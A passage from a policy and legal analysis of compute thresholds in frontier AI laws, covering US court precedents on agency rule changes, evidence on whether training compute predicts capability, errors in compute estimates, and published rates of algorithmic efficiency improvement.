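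The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a combined AI bill that could reach the floor in December. Because the revised text was still unpublished at the end of November, that timetable looks hard to meet. Democrats take over the committee in January, so a reintroduced bill would start under different leadership. In *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*, Keith (2026) expects Rep. Frank Pallone of New Jersey to become chairman. Anyone preparing evidence for a reintroduced bill should first check whether its text still allows only increases in the threshold.

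### Updating thresholds under other laws

Most other texts allow the number to move in either direction but leave the decision to different bodies.

| Text | Who can change the number | What the review considers |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | The Under Secretary, upward only | Which level best covers the models that present catastrophic risk and no others |
| California SB 53 | The state legislature, after yearly advice from the Department of Technology | Whether the definition still fits models at the frontier |
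| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act of 2024 (defunct bill) | Congress, after advice from the Secretary of Commerce at least every two years | Models' ability to pose chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | Whether the number reflects the state of the art |

California's first review is due by 1 January 2027. SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to recommend whether and how to update the definition of "frontier model" so that it applies to foundation models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". That standard is relative, although the law's duties concern catastrophic risk, which is absolute. Tests showing that a very advanced model is harmless would be central to an argument for raising the threshold under the FRONTIER Act, but they would carry much less weight in the California review, where the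 question is whether the model is at the frontier. Comparing its scores with those of the best models would be more useful there.

SB 53 also requires the department to consider whether developers can tell before training, if possible, that the law will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can check the result. These criteria favour compute over capability tests, so anyone who wants California to use test results has to explain how developers and outsiders could apply them. The department must also follow federal definitions as far as they are consistent with the law's purposes. An increase under the FRONTIER Act could therefore lead California to raise its number too, although the department only advises and the legislature decides. New York's legislature can likewise amend the definitions in the RAISE Act, and Illinois's can amend those in SB 315.

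The 2024 federal bill gave the executive branch even less power over the threshold than the FRONTIER Act would. Under the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (AGORA, 2024), the Secretary of Commerce could only recommend that Congress raise or lower it, and had to base the recommendation on what models could do. The bill also covered specialised models for biology, chemistry, nuclear development and cyber operations that exceeded 10^26. For its safety tests, it required officials to measure how well a person could create a biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber threat without the model. Either side in a dispute about the threshold could use that baseline to separate what the model adds from what an attacker could do anyway.

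California's vetoed SB 1047 shows how a definition can adjust without a regulator. The version that the state senate passed in May 2024 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any other model trained with enough compute to make it likely to perform as well as a 10^26 model from 2024. As algorithms improved, this second test would have caught models with less and less compute. The final version dropped the second test and added a requirement that training cost more than $100 million, a figure that only new legislation could change. *Legal Considerations* describes the senate version's design as protection against under-inclusion and the final version's as protection against over-inclusion.

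In the EU, the Commission can raise or lower its 10^25 FLOP threshold by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the Council can block. The AI Act lists algorithmic improvements and better hardware as reasons for a change. A provider that only wants its own model treated differently can contest the presumption when it notifies the Commission, by pointing to the model's specific characteristics. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the model stays in the regulated class. The FRONTIER Act has no equivalent, so a developer with one demonstrably harmless model would have to seek a higher threshold, which would also exempt every other model in the same range.

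### What federal courts would ask of the regulator

The FRONTIER Act requires the Under Secretary to follow the rulemaking procedure in the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 statute that governs how US federal agencies make rules. Under the APA, a court can strike down a rule that is "arbitrary" or "capricious", and two Supreme Court decisions explain what this means when an agency changes a policy. Both decisions would bind a federal AI regulator unless Congress wrote a different standard of review.

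In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held that an agency must give a reasoned explanation for rescinding a rule, just as it must for making one. It has to examine the relevant data and connect the facts it finds to its choice. In 1981, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had rescinded a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars, before the rule took effect. Carmakers were planning to install automatic belts that passengers could detach, and the agency said it could no longer be confident that the rule would save many lives. The Court found the agency's explanation inadequate because it had never considered requiring airbags alone. The Court accepted that serious uncertainty can justify revoking a rule, but only if the agency explains the uncertainty and the record supports it.

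An Under Secretary who raised the threshold to 10^27 would face the same questions, and saying that the science is unsettled wouldn't be enough to answer them. If commenters had submitted tests showing dangerous capabilities in models between 10^26 and 10^27, the Under Secretary would have to address those tests. The bill also offers an obvious alternative: raising the revenue and spending figures and leaving the compute threshold alone. Ignoring that option would look much like the agency's failure to consider an airbag requirement in *State Farm*.

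In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), broadcasters challenged the Federal Communications Commission for penalising isolated swear words that it had previously tolerated. The Supreme Court held that an agency generally doesn't need a stronger justification for changing a policy than for adopting a new one. It must acknowledge the change and give good reasons for the new policy, but it doesn't have to prove that the new policy is better than the old one. It needs a more detailed explanation if its new findings contradict earlier ones or if people have relied heavily on the old policy.

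The first of these exceptions could matter a great deal under the FRONTIER Act because the Under Secretary has to publish the basis for each review. Suppose a 2029 review finds that models between 10^26 and 10^27 pose catastrophic risk, and the next review, under a new administration, finds that they don't. The Under Secretary would have to explain what had changed, such as better defences or better tests. Reliance would matter more under a law that allowed the threshold to be lowered. A developer that had planned a billion-dollar training run to stay just below the old threshold could reasonably ask the agency to consider that.

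Someone challenging a decision to raise or lower a threshold only has to show that the agency overlooked or misread important evidence, or gave reasons that don't support its choice. They don't have to prove that a particular model is dangerous or harmless, and the court doesn't have to work out the correct threshold. The time to submit test results is the comment period, because courts normally look only at the material the agency had when it decided, and results first produced in court will usually be too late.

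These decisions don't bind the states or the EU. The California review produces advice for the state legislature, and challenges to the Commission's decisions go to EU courts.

### Precedents from workplace safety and air pollution

Some older disputes about limits on dangerous substances resemble the dispute about compute thresholds more closely, but their outcomes depended on the wording of other statutes. An AI regulator or a court could learn from those decisions without having to follow them.

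In *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), usually called the Benzene case, the Supreme Court struck down an Occupational Safety and Health Administration rule that cut the workplace limit for benzene from 10 parts per million to 1. The agency had assumed that no level was safe, though the studies linking benzene to leukaemia mostly involved exposures well above 10. Four of the nine justices said in the lead opinion that before tightening the limit, the agency had to show that a significant risk was more likely than not at the existing one. As rough guidance, they said that a one-in-a-billion chance of death clearly wouldn't be significant, while a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance significant. The agency didn't need scientific certainty and could use cautious assumptions if reputable science supported them. In 1987 it adopted the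 same limit, this time with an estimate of the risk.

A regulator with power to lower a compute threshold could repeat the mistake the agency first made with benzene. Evidence that models trained with 10^27 operations are dangerous doesn't show that models trained with 3 × 10^25 are, just as leukaemia at high exposures didn't prove a significant risk at low ones. The regulator would need evidence about the models that the lower threshold would add. But the Benzene decision interpreted the Occupational Safety and Health Act, and another statute can require less. The decision also has little to do with section 3(f) as it stands, because the Under Secretary can't tighten the threshold.

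*Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976) shows how a statute can allow a regulator to act before harm is proven. The Clean Air Act let the Environmental Protection Agency regulate fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger" public health, and the agency used this power to order refiners to reduce the lead in petrol. Manufacturers of lead additives argued that the agency had to prove that lead from petrol had actually harmed people, which was difficult because people also absorbed lead from food, water and paint. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the order by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that to endanger means to threaten harm, so the agency could act on a reasonable assessment of risk. A lower probability of harm could be enough if the possible harm was greater. Congress later rewrote the provision to cover emissions that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" health.

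The FRONTIER Act's phrase "foreseeable and material risk" also refers to danger before harm occurs. A defender of the threshold could cite *Ethyl* to argue that regulators need not wait for an AI model to kill 50 people before counting it as dangerous. A critic could answer that "material" sets a minimum likelihood, much as "significant" did in the Benzene case. The argument from *Ethyl* would probably get a careful hearing, because appeals over emergency orders would go to the court that decided that case, but it would still be an analogy with a different statute.

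The Clean Air Act also puts the burden of proof on the party seeking an exemption. Section 112 lists hazardous air pollutants, and anyone can ask the Environmental Protection Agency to remove one. The petitioner must show that there is adequate data to determine that the substance "may not reasonably be anticipated to cause" adverse effects on health or the environment, so missing data counts against removal. The agency has removed only a handful of substances from a list of nearly 190 since Congress wrote it in 1990. Under an AI law with the same test, a developer seeking to exempt its model would have to show that testers had looked hard enough to find a dangerous capability, not just that nobody had found one.

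That test covers one substance at a time, like the EU's procedure for individual models. Section 112 has another test for removing a whole category of industrial sources, which is closer to raising a compute threshold. If the pollutant may cause cancer, the agency must determine that no source in the category creates a lifetime cancer risk above one in a million for the most exposed person. If Congress applied the same approach to AI, a single dangerous model trained with between 10^26 and 10^27 operations would block an increase to 10^27, however many harmless models were in the same range. The "best calculated" test in the FRONTIER Act is less strict, because the Under Secretary could still conclude that sparing the harmless models was worth missing the dangerous one.

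## Testing whether training compute predicts dangerous capability

Whichever legal test applies, the case for a compute threshold rests on the factual claim that training compute helps to separate dangerous models from harmless ones. Heim and Koessler argue for this claim by linking compute to loss, loss to capability and capability to risk. The evidence is strong for the first link, moderate for the second and thin for the third.

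### What scaling laws show

Researchers establish a scaling law by training a series of models that differ mainly in size and measuring each one's loss on text it hasn't seen. For language models the loss falls along a smooth curve, roughly

loss ≈ k × compute^(−a),

where k and a are constants that depend on the design and the data. In 2020 OpenAI researchers put a at about 0.05, which means that ten times as much compute cuts the loss by about 11%. The pattern held over many orders of magnitude, and other laboratories have found similar curves.

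Scaling laws come from controlled experiments, so the evidence for them is good, but it applies only within a series of models. A scaling law predicts what happens when one developer repeats the same recipe with more compute, but not whether one company's model will beat a smaller model that another company trained on better data. Heim and Koessler also note that scaling laws are patterns in past results, which may not continue.

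### From loss to capability, and from capability to danger

Lower loss matters to a regulator only if it leads to useful abilities. Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, compared models on GPQA Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions, and on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Below 10^24 FLOP, most models did little better than guessing on the science questions. Above that, accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points with each tenfold increase in compute. On the mathematics problems the gain was about 17 points, with much more scatter. Denain had no compute estimates for many of the best models, including OpenAI's o1, so the trend leaves out some of the models a regulator would care about most.

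Capability doesn't always rise smoothly with training compute. Heim and Koessler cite tasks on which larger models did worse, although performance on some of them recovered with further scaling. They also describe apparent jumps in capability, which can arise when a test counts only fully correct answers. Many dangerous abilities are similarly all-or-nothing. For example, a piece of attack code either works or doesn't.

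Meta's Llama 3.1 release of July 2024 comes close to a controlled comparison of finished products, because Meta trained all three models, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens each. They score 115.5, 125.1 and 127.7 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Scores rise with compute, but going from 8 to 70 billion parameters took about 11 times as much compute and added nearly 10 points, while going from 70 to 405 billion took about 5 times as much and added fewer than 3. The uncertainty ranges of the two larger models overlap almost completely.

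The last link, from capability to danger, depends on many factors outside the model. Heim and Koessler list the number and skill of malicious actors, whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, and how well society copes with attacks. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* adds that compute does not reflect how developers distribute a model or how widely people adopt it. Greater capability can also reduce some risks, because a more accurate model makes fewer mistakes. Heim and Koessler say there is no data to show which effect is larger.

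*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, provides some of the most direct evidence on a dangerous ability. The institute tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network and a 7-step attack on a simulated industrial control system. Performance rose in proportion to the logarithm of inference compute, with no sign of levelling off. The same model therefore gets further through an attack when its operator uses more compute to run it, although its training compute hasn't changed.

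### Why a high overall correlation proves little

A legal compute threshold has to separate models trained with fairly similar amounts of compute, such as 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 operations. A high correlation between compute and capability across several hundred models is weak evidence that it can. Even if the correlation is 0.9, where 1 is a perfect straight line and 0 is no linear relation, most of it comes from easy comparisons, such as a modern chatbot against a hobbyist's model trained with a hundred-thousandth of the compute.

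Statisticians call this problem restriction of range. If the relation is linear and the scatter around it is the same everywhere, the correlation in a narrower group is

r′ = r × u ÷ √(1 − r² + r²u²),

where r is the overall correlation and u is the spread of log compute in the narrower group divided by the spread in the full one. Suppose that r is 0.9 across models spaced evenly from 10^21 to 10^26. For models within a single tenfold band, u is 0.2 and the correlation falls to 0.38. Compute explained 81% of the variation in capability across the full range but explains only about 15% within the band.

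Release date is a second problem. Training compute for notable models has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, according to Heim and Koessler, while data and training methods have also improved. Pooling models from several years in one chart makes all of that improvement look like an effect of compute. Qwen2-72B, which Alibaba released in June 2024, and Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2025, both took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, but their index scores are 125.3 and 140.4. Compute explains none of that 15-point gap, which is three-quarters of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Epoch AI warns that because general capability correlates strongly with both compute and release date, correlations depend on the range of models in the sample.

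Models released within a few months of each other can also score very differently at similar training compute. Four models from 2024 with about 70 billion parameters each took between 7 × 10^24 and 8 × 10^24 operations to train. Their scores range from 119.1 for Llama 3-70B, released in April, to 129.3 for Qwen2.5-72B, released in September. This 10-point spread is nearly four times the gain Meta got from using five times as much compute in July.

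### Running the test

A fair test asks how well compute sorts models near the threshold at one point in time. It has six steps.

1. Choose the models before looking at their scores. They should be of one type, such as text models, come from a period of six months or so, and have compute within about a factor of ten of the threshold on either side.
2. Count every model's compute by the same rule and attach an error range. Leave out any model whose compute somebody inferred from its test scores, because that inference assumes the relation under test.
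3. Score each model on the ability that the law is concerned with, and make the same effort at elicitation on both sides of the threshold. If testers search hard only above it, they will find dangerous models only above it, and the threshold will look perfect.
4. Control for date. A short period does much of this. A longer one needs an equation such as score = a + b × log₁₀(compute) + c × date, in which b is the gain from a tenfold increase in compute at a fixed date. If the largest models are also the newest, the data can't separate b from c.
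5. Move the threshold from high to low and record two rates at each stop: the share of target models covered (sensitivity) and the share of other models covered (1 − specificity). Plotted against each other, they form a receiver operating characteristic curve. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen target model used more compute than a randomly chosen other model. An area of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect sorting.
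6. Report the uncertainty. The usual way is to repeat the calculation thousands of times, drawing the models at random with replacement and each compute figure from within its error range.

Epoch AI's published figures are enough for a small version of this test. The nine models below all came out in 2024. *Compute-intensive models*, an early 2025 copy of Epoch's database, has compute estimates for seven of them, and a later Epoch list has the other two. None of the estimates relies on benchmark scores. The index scores come from Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

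| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 125.5 |
| Qwen2-72B | 3.0 × 10^24 | 125.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.9 × 10^24 | 126.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.8 × 10^24 | 129.3 |
| Llama 3-70B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 119.1 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 125.1 |
| Mistral Large | 1.1 × 10^25 | 120.9 |
| Grok-2 | 3.0 × 10^25 | 130.4 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 127.7 |

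Suppose that the target class is the three highest scorers: Grok-2, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.1-405B.

| Threshold | Target models covered | Other models covered |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^24 | 3 of 3 | 4 of 6 |
| 10^25 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 6 |
| 2 × 10^25 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 6 |
| 10^26 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 6 |

There are 18 ways to pair a target model with a non-target model, and the target model used more compute in 15 of them, so the area under the curve is 0.83. This is weak evidence that compute predicts capability, because a result at least this good would occur by chance one time in 12 if the two were unrelated.

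The figure is also sensitive to choices in the analysis. Epoch estimated the compute of the three Llama models with 70 billion parameters by averaging two methods, but used only the parameter formula for Qwen2.5-72B. Applying the formula to all four lowers the Llama estimates to 6.3 × 10^24 and raises the area from 0.83 to 0.94. Narrowing the target class to the top two models, with Epoch's original estimates, lowers the area to 0.64. Adding ten small, weak models to the original list would raise it to 0.94 without improving the sorting near any threshold. An expert witness who reports a single number should therefore have to show how it changes under other reasonable choices.

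A 2025 comparison across the American threshold of 10^26 operations gives weaker support for compute as a predictor of capability. Epoch estimates that xAI trained Grok 3 with 4.6 × 10^26 operations. For Kimi K2, released within months of Grok 3, *Synthetic pretraining tracker* lists 15.5 trillion tokens and 32 billion active parameters (the part of the model that works on any one token), so the formula gives 3.0 × 10^24. Grok 3 used about 150 times as much compute and is the only one of the two that the threshold covers, yet it scores 138.7 against Kimi K2's 140.4, a difference well within the margin of error. Epoch says that developers of open-weight models such as Kimi K2 seem to tune them to benchmarks more aggressively, so Grok 3 may be the more capable model.

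These examples use an index of general capability because the figures exist. A regulator should use a measure of danger instead. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, an assessment of Anthropic's Mythos models, combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a similar index. Most of these benchmarks measure how well a model can build working exploits, which is much closer to the harm in the FRONTIER Act than answering science questions is.

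The small number of models will limit any such test. According to Epoch AI, Grok 3 became the first model in its dataset above 10^26 in February 2025, and about 30 notable models would exceed that figure by the start of 2027. Fewer still will be dangerous. In the invented market used earlier, a threshold of 10^26 covered 7 of 10 dangerous models. If those ten are treated as a sample of future models, a standard 95% interval for the threshold's sensitivity runs from 40% to 89%.

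### Error in the compute figures

Developers rarely publish training compute, so outsiders estimate it. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes the main methods. The preferred one counts operations, usually with a formula based on parameters and tokens. Another is based on chips and training time, adjusted for the share of their rated speed that chips achieve in practice, typically 30% to 50%. The least reliable infers compute from benchmark scores. Epoch is 90% sure that the true figure is within a factor of 3 of an estimate labelled "Confident", 10 for "Likely" and 31 for "Speculative".

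Errors of this size can move a model across a threshold. Epoch's database lists GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10^25, with a range from 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25, which includes the European threshold of 10^25. For Llama 3.1-70B, the parameter formula gives 6.3 × 10^24, while the chip hours Meta reported give 9.98 × 10^24, just under 10^25. In its 2025 list, Epoch identified 33 models above 10^25 and another 22 that probably fell below it but might not have.

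Estimates of GPT-4.5's training compute fall on both sides of the American threshold. Epoch lists the model at 6.4 × 10^25 operations. The blogger tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, assumes the model used ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute, or about 2 × 10^26. *How to update if pre-training is dead*, a LessWrong post, implies between 3 × 10^26 and 6 × 10^26. None of these estimates is reliable enough to show whether the law would cover the model.

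Inferring compute from benchmarks creates the circularity that the second step guards against. Epoch checked this method on models whose compute it knew and found that the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method put Qwen2.5-72B at 1.5 × 10^25, above the European threshold, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24. Epoch tells users to exclude such estimates from any study of how compute relates to benchmark scores. This removes GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and leaves a sample in which open-weight models are over-represented. One contributor to the discussion of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* similarly said that compute data is much scarcer for closed models, especially recent ones.

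Noise in the compute figures also makes the relation look weaker than it is. If "Confident" estimates are off by the full factor of 3, the error within a tenfold band is about as large as the real spread among the models. Half the variation in the estimates would then be noise, and a true correlation of 0.38 would appear as about 0.27. A critic who finds a weak relation in public estimates hasn't shown that developers' own records would give the same result. The European Commission is better placed to run the test, because providers above 10^25 have to notify it.

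### Which operations count

Even perfect records leave open which operations belong in the total. In a joint essay with writers from Google DeepMind, Epoch AI explains that pre-training made up 90% to 99% of training compute when the EU drafted the AI Act, so the choice hardly mattered. It matters more now, because developers rely on several other uses of compute:

- **Reinforcement learning.** OpenAI's o1 probably started from GPT-4o and used less than 10% more compute, yet its accuracy on GPQA Diamond rose from 48% to 77%. Part of the gain came from letting the model reason for longer when answering.
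- **Distillation**, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance for 3% of the training compute. Most rules count only the student's run.
- **Synthetic data**, meaning training text that another model writes. Producing it took about 25% of the pre-training budget for Microsoft's phi-4, which the essay calls an extreme case. The AI Act counts this compute and the Biden order did not.
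- **Reward models**, which grade answers during reinforcement learning. The essay says that current rules leave out the compute spent on building them.

A hypothetical model shows how much the rule can matter. Its developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations for pre-training, 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning and 1.5 × 10^25 for synthetic data, and distils it from a teacher model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations.

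| What the total includes | Total (FLOP) | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only, as Heim and Koessler propose | 7 × 10^25 | No |
| Plus reinforcement learning | 9 × 10^25 | No |
| Plus synthetic data | 1.05 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Plus training the teacher | 1.95 × 10^26 | Yes |

Epoch's totals include compute for pre-training and post-training but not for generating synthetic data, so an analyst who uses them to judge the European threshold is applying a different rule from the one in the Act. A broader count doesn't necessarily predict capability better. It weights every operation equally, although an operation used for reinforcement learning may add far more capability than one used for pre-training.

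### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

GPT-5 is probably an exception to the rule that more training compute produces a better model. Every earlier GPT model had used more training compute than its predecessor, but *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (Epoch AI, 2025) concludes that GPT-5 probably broke that pattern because OpenAI concentrated on scaling up post-training on a smaller model. Epoch AI is confident that GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5 but not about the exact figures.

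GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, scores 137.2 on the Capabilities Index. GPT-5, released that August, scores 150 but used less training compute. A threshold set between their compute totals would have covered GPT-4.5 and missed GPT-5, the stronger model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone* quotes the Epoch analyst Josh You, who believes OpenAI was disappointed by GPT-4.5's coding compared with a smaller model from Anthropic.

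The pair doesn't show that pre-training had stopped working. The blogger tmychow fitted a trend to the eight text-only Llama 3 models that Meta released in 2024 and found that GPT-4.5 performed at least as well as the trend predicted for its extra pre-training compute. Developers had found a way to improve their models with less compute. Epoch's analysts thought that GPT-6 would probably not repeat the drop in compute. The pair is strong evidence that ranking by compute can put two leading models in the wrong order, but weaker evidence against a low threshold that would cover both.

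### Hooker's and Cohere's case, and the reply

Sara Hooker, who led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in a 2024 essay. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*) and that fixed thresholds are likely to fail. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) summarises her argument for policymakers. Cohere sells language models, so it has a commercial interest in the rules.

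Cohere first argues that compute isn't the same as capability, because developers can improve a model without more compute by removing duplicates from the data, fine-tuning, giving the model tools or changing its design. One of its examples is Falcon 180B, which much smaller models such as Llama 3 8B outperform. Falcon 180B also scores lower on Epoch's index, at 111.3 compared with 116.6 for Llama 3 8B. But Cohere compares models by parameters, not compute, and its examples mix models of different ages. All the models it names are also small relative to the thresholds, so they don't show that compute predicts capability poorly near 10^25 or 10^26.

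The second argument is that risk depends not only on capability but also on the training data, the safety measures and the setting in which people use a model. Cohere adds that developers may design models to stay just under a threshold and that regulators may neglect harms that are already happening. Cohere also said in July 2024 that existing models were unlikely to meet the thresholds. That was probably right about 10^26 but wrong about 10^25, which Inflection AI had reported reaching in November 2023 and GPT-4 had probably passed earlier.

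Heim and Koessler accept much of this, and they cite estimates that post-training improvements can be worth 5 to 20 times more training compute. But they argue that Hooker holds thresholds to the wrong standard, because a first filter only has to set aside models that are very unlikely to cause large-scale harm, not rank the rest by risk. They expect any weakening of the link between compute and capability to be gradual, which would give regulators time to adjust.

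The two sides make partly different claims, which need different tests. Heim and Koessler defend the threshold as a filter, so their claim is about the models it leaves out. To test it, researchers would pick models at random from below the threshold and check them for dangerous abilities as thoroughly as they check models above it. If they tested 60 and found none with dangerous abilities, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of the models below the threshold were dangerous. Ruling out a rate of 1% would take about 300 models, again with none found dangerous. A few dangerous models in a sample of 60 would seriously weaken the case for a filter, even if compute ranked the models above the threshold well.

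Testing Hooker's claim that compute is a poor proxy requires comparing compute with other measures. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute. Researchers could choose the weights using one year's models, then see whether the combined measure separates the next year's dangerous models from the harmless ones better than training compute alone. Testing on later models matters because almost any formula with an extra term will fit the old ones better. If the combined measure did clearly better, Hooker would be right about the thresholds now in law. Legislators would still have to decide how to apply the combined measure, because a developer can estimate training compute in advance, but inference compute depends partly on the model's users.

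## Using efficiency trends to show that a threshold has gone out of date

Comparing models released around the same time shows how well a threshold works at that time, but a law may keep the same number for years while two trends make it out of date. Developers keep finding ways to reach a given ability with fewer operations, so a dangerous model may eventually fall below the threshold. The largest developers also use more operations each year, so more models cross it. The first trend supports critics who say the threshold catches too few models, and the second supports those who say it catches too many. The first is much harder to measure, and published estimates of its speed range from almost nothing to several hundredfold a year.

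### The formula and its starting point

Algorithmic efficiency improves when developers can reach the same capability with less training compute. The gain may come from a better network design, a better training method or better data. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, then

compute needed after t years = starting compute ÷ g^t.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives an example in which efficiency triples each year, so a model that needed 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2022 would need only about 1,000 two years later. For a capability that first took 10^26 operations, the same calculation gives very different answers depending on which published rate is used.

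| Improvement a year | Compute needed after two years | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| 3x | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| 6x | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| 16x | 3.9 × 10^23 | 10 months |
| 60x | 2.8 × 10^22 | 7 months |

A developer repeating the result after two years would still be just above the European threshold at 3x, but below every threshold now in law at any of the other rates.

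The starting compute has to come from a real model that has the capability, not from the threshold itself. Saying that the 10^26 in President Biden's October 2023 order was equivalent to 2.8 × 10^24 two years later assumes that a model at 10^26 would have been dangerous in 2023. Nobody could have tested that, because the first known model of that size, Grok 3, was still more than a year away. If the first model able to carry out a billion-dollar cyberattack takes 5 × 10^26 operations to train, other developers could match it below 10^26 after about 18 months with efficiency improving 3x a year, 11 months at 6x or 7 months at 16x.

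A threshold set in dollars goes out of date even faster if it is meant to track a fixed level of danger, because chips also get cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts that improvement at about 1.3x a year. Combined with even the slowest rate in the table, this would cut the cost of the same capability from Heim and Koessler's $70 million for a run of 10^26 operations in 2024 to under $5 million by 2026.

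### Where 3x, 6x and 16x come from

The 3x figure comes from a 2024 study, *Algorithmic progress in language models*. The researchers started with a scaling law that predicts a model's loss from its number of parameters and amount of training data. They added an "effective" size and an "effective" amount of data, which grow by a constant percentage each year, and estimated how fast these must grow to explain why newer models of the same size do better. The study covers only pre-training from 2012 to 2023, so it is now mainly of historical interest. The researchers also assumed that all laboratories were equally good at any given date. Parker Whitfill, who worked on a rival estimate, has argued that this assumption could make the result as much as nine times too high.

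Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale of capability, the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They then had to separate the effect of compute from the effect of better methods, and did so in two steps:

1. They took three families of Meta's Llama models. Within a family the recipe is the same and only the size differs, so the slope shows how much capability extra compute buys. They call this slope k, and it averaged 0.168 for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute.
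2. They measured how fast the best models were improving beyond what their compute explained. This came to 0.297 units a year.

Getting that yearly gain from compute alone would take e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6 times as much compute, so efficiency improves about 6x a year. This estimate depends heavily on k and comes from only 12 models. The first two Llama families give about 5x and 4x, but Llama 3.1 gives 20x, because extra compute improved that family less and the rest of its progress is counted as efficiency. The full range is 1x to 50x. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no good reason to exclude it.

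The highest figures come from Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group that studies extreme risks from AI. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), he estimated how fast the training compute needed to reach a given score on an index of ten benchmarks was falling. For each of a series of score levels, he drew a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them. The median rate was 16x a year, and an average weighted by his own judgement was about 60x. His overall estimate is 20x, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x. MIRI researchers have proposed an international ban on training runs above a set amount of compute, so a fast rate suits their case for acting soon.

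Unlike the other two rates, Scher's measures what he calls catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls. Ho and colleagues wanted to measure only improvements in methods, so they excluded models trained to imitate larger ones. Catch-up progress is usually the better measure for arguing that a threshold misses dangerous models, because a small model that copies a dangerous ability from a large one is still dangerous.

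Catch-up rates are also easier to exaggerate. In Scher's analysis, the rate is about 2x a year at one level and about 30,000x at another. The higher rate starts from Grok 3, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched about a week later with far less compute on Epoch's estimates, and methods almost certainly did not improve that much in a week. When Scher removed Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, the weighted average fell to 44x and the median stayed at 16x. The method also selects the lowest compute estimate, which is often an underestimate. If ten equally efficient models each have an estimate that is 90% likely to be within a factor of 3 of the truth, the model with the lowest estimate will typically look almost three times as efficient as it is.

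DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on 29 September 2025, scored about 66 on the index with an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 operations. Scher predicted that within a year some model would reach 65 with around 1.9 × 10^23. One of his critics predicted 3 × 10^23, which is still a fall of nearly 13x. The year is now up, so an expert who relies on either rate should be ready to say how the predictions turned out, using the 2025 version of the index.

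*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 blog post, lists three estimates of around 3x to 4x a year: Epoch's older rate, a guess by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and a calculation from falling prices. Their agreement is weaker evidence for the lower figure than it looks, because only the first measures training compute directly. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, who worked on both the 3x and the 6x estimates, now guesses 10x a year once post-training is included, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. He adds that his answer might change from day to day.

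### Whether a rate holds near the threshold

Every estimate that gives a single rate of efficiency improvement assumes that the rate is the same for small and large training runs. Ho and colleagues say that efficiency might improve faster at 10^25 operations than at 10^21, but they lacked the data to test this.

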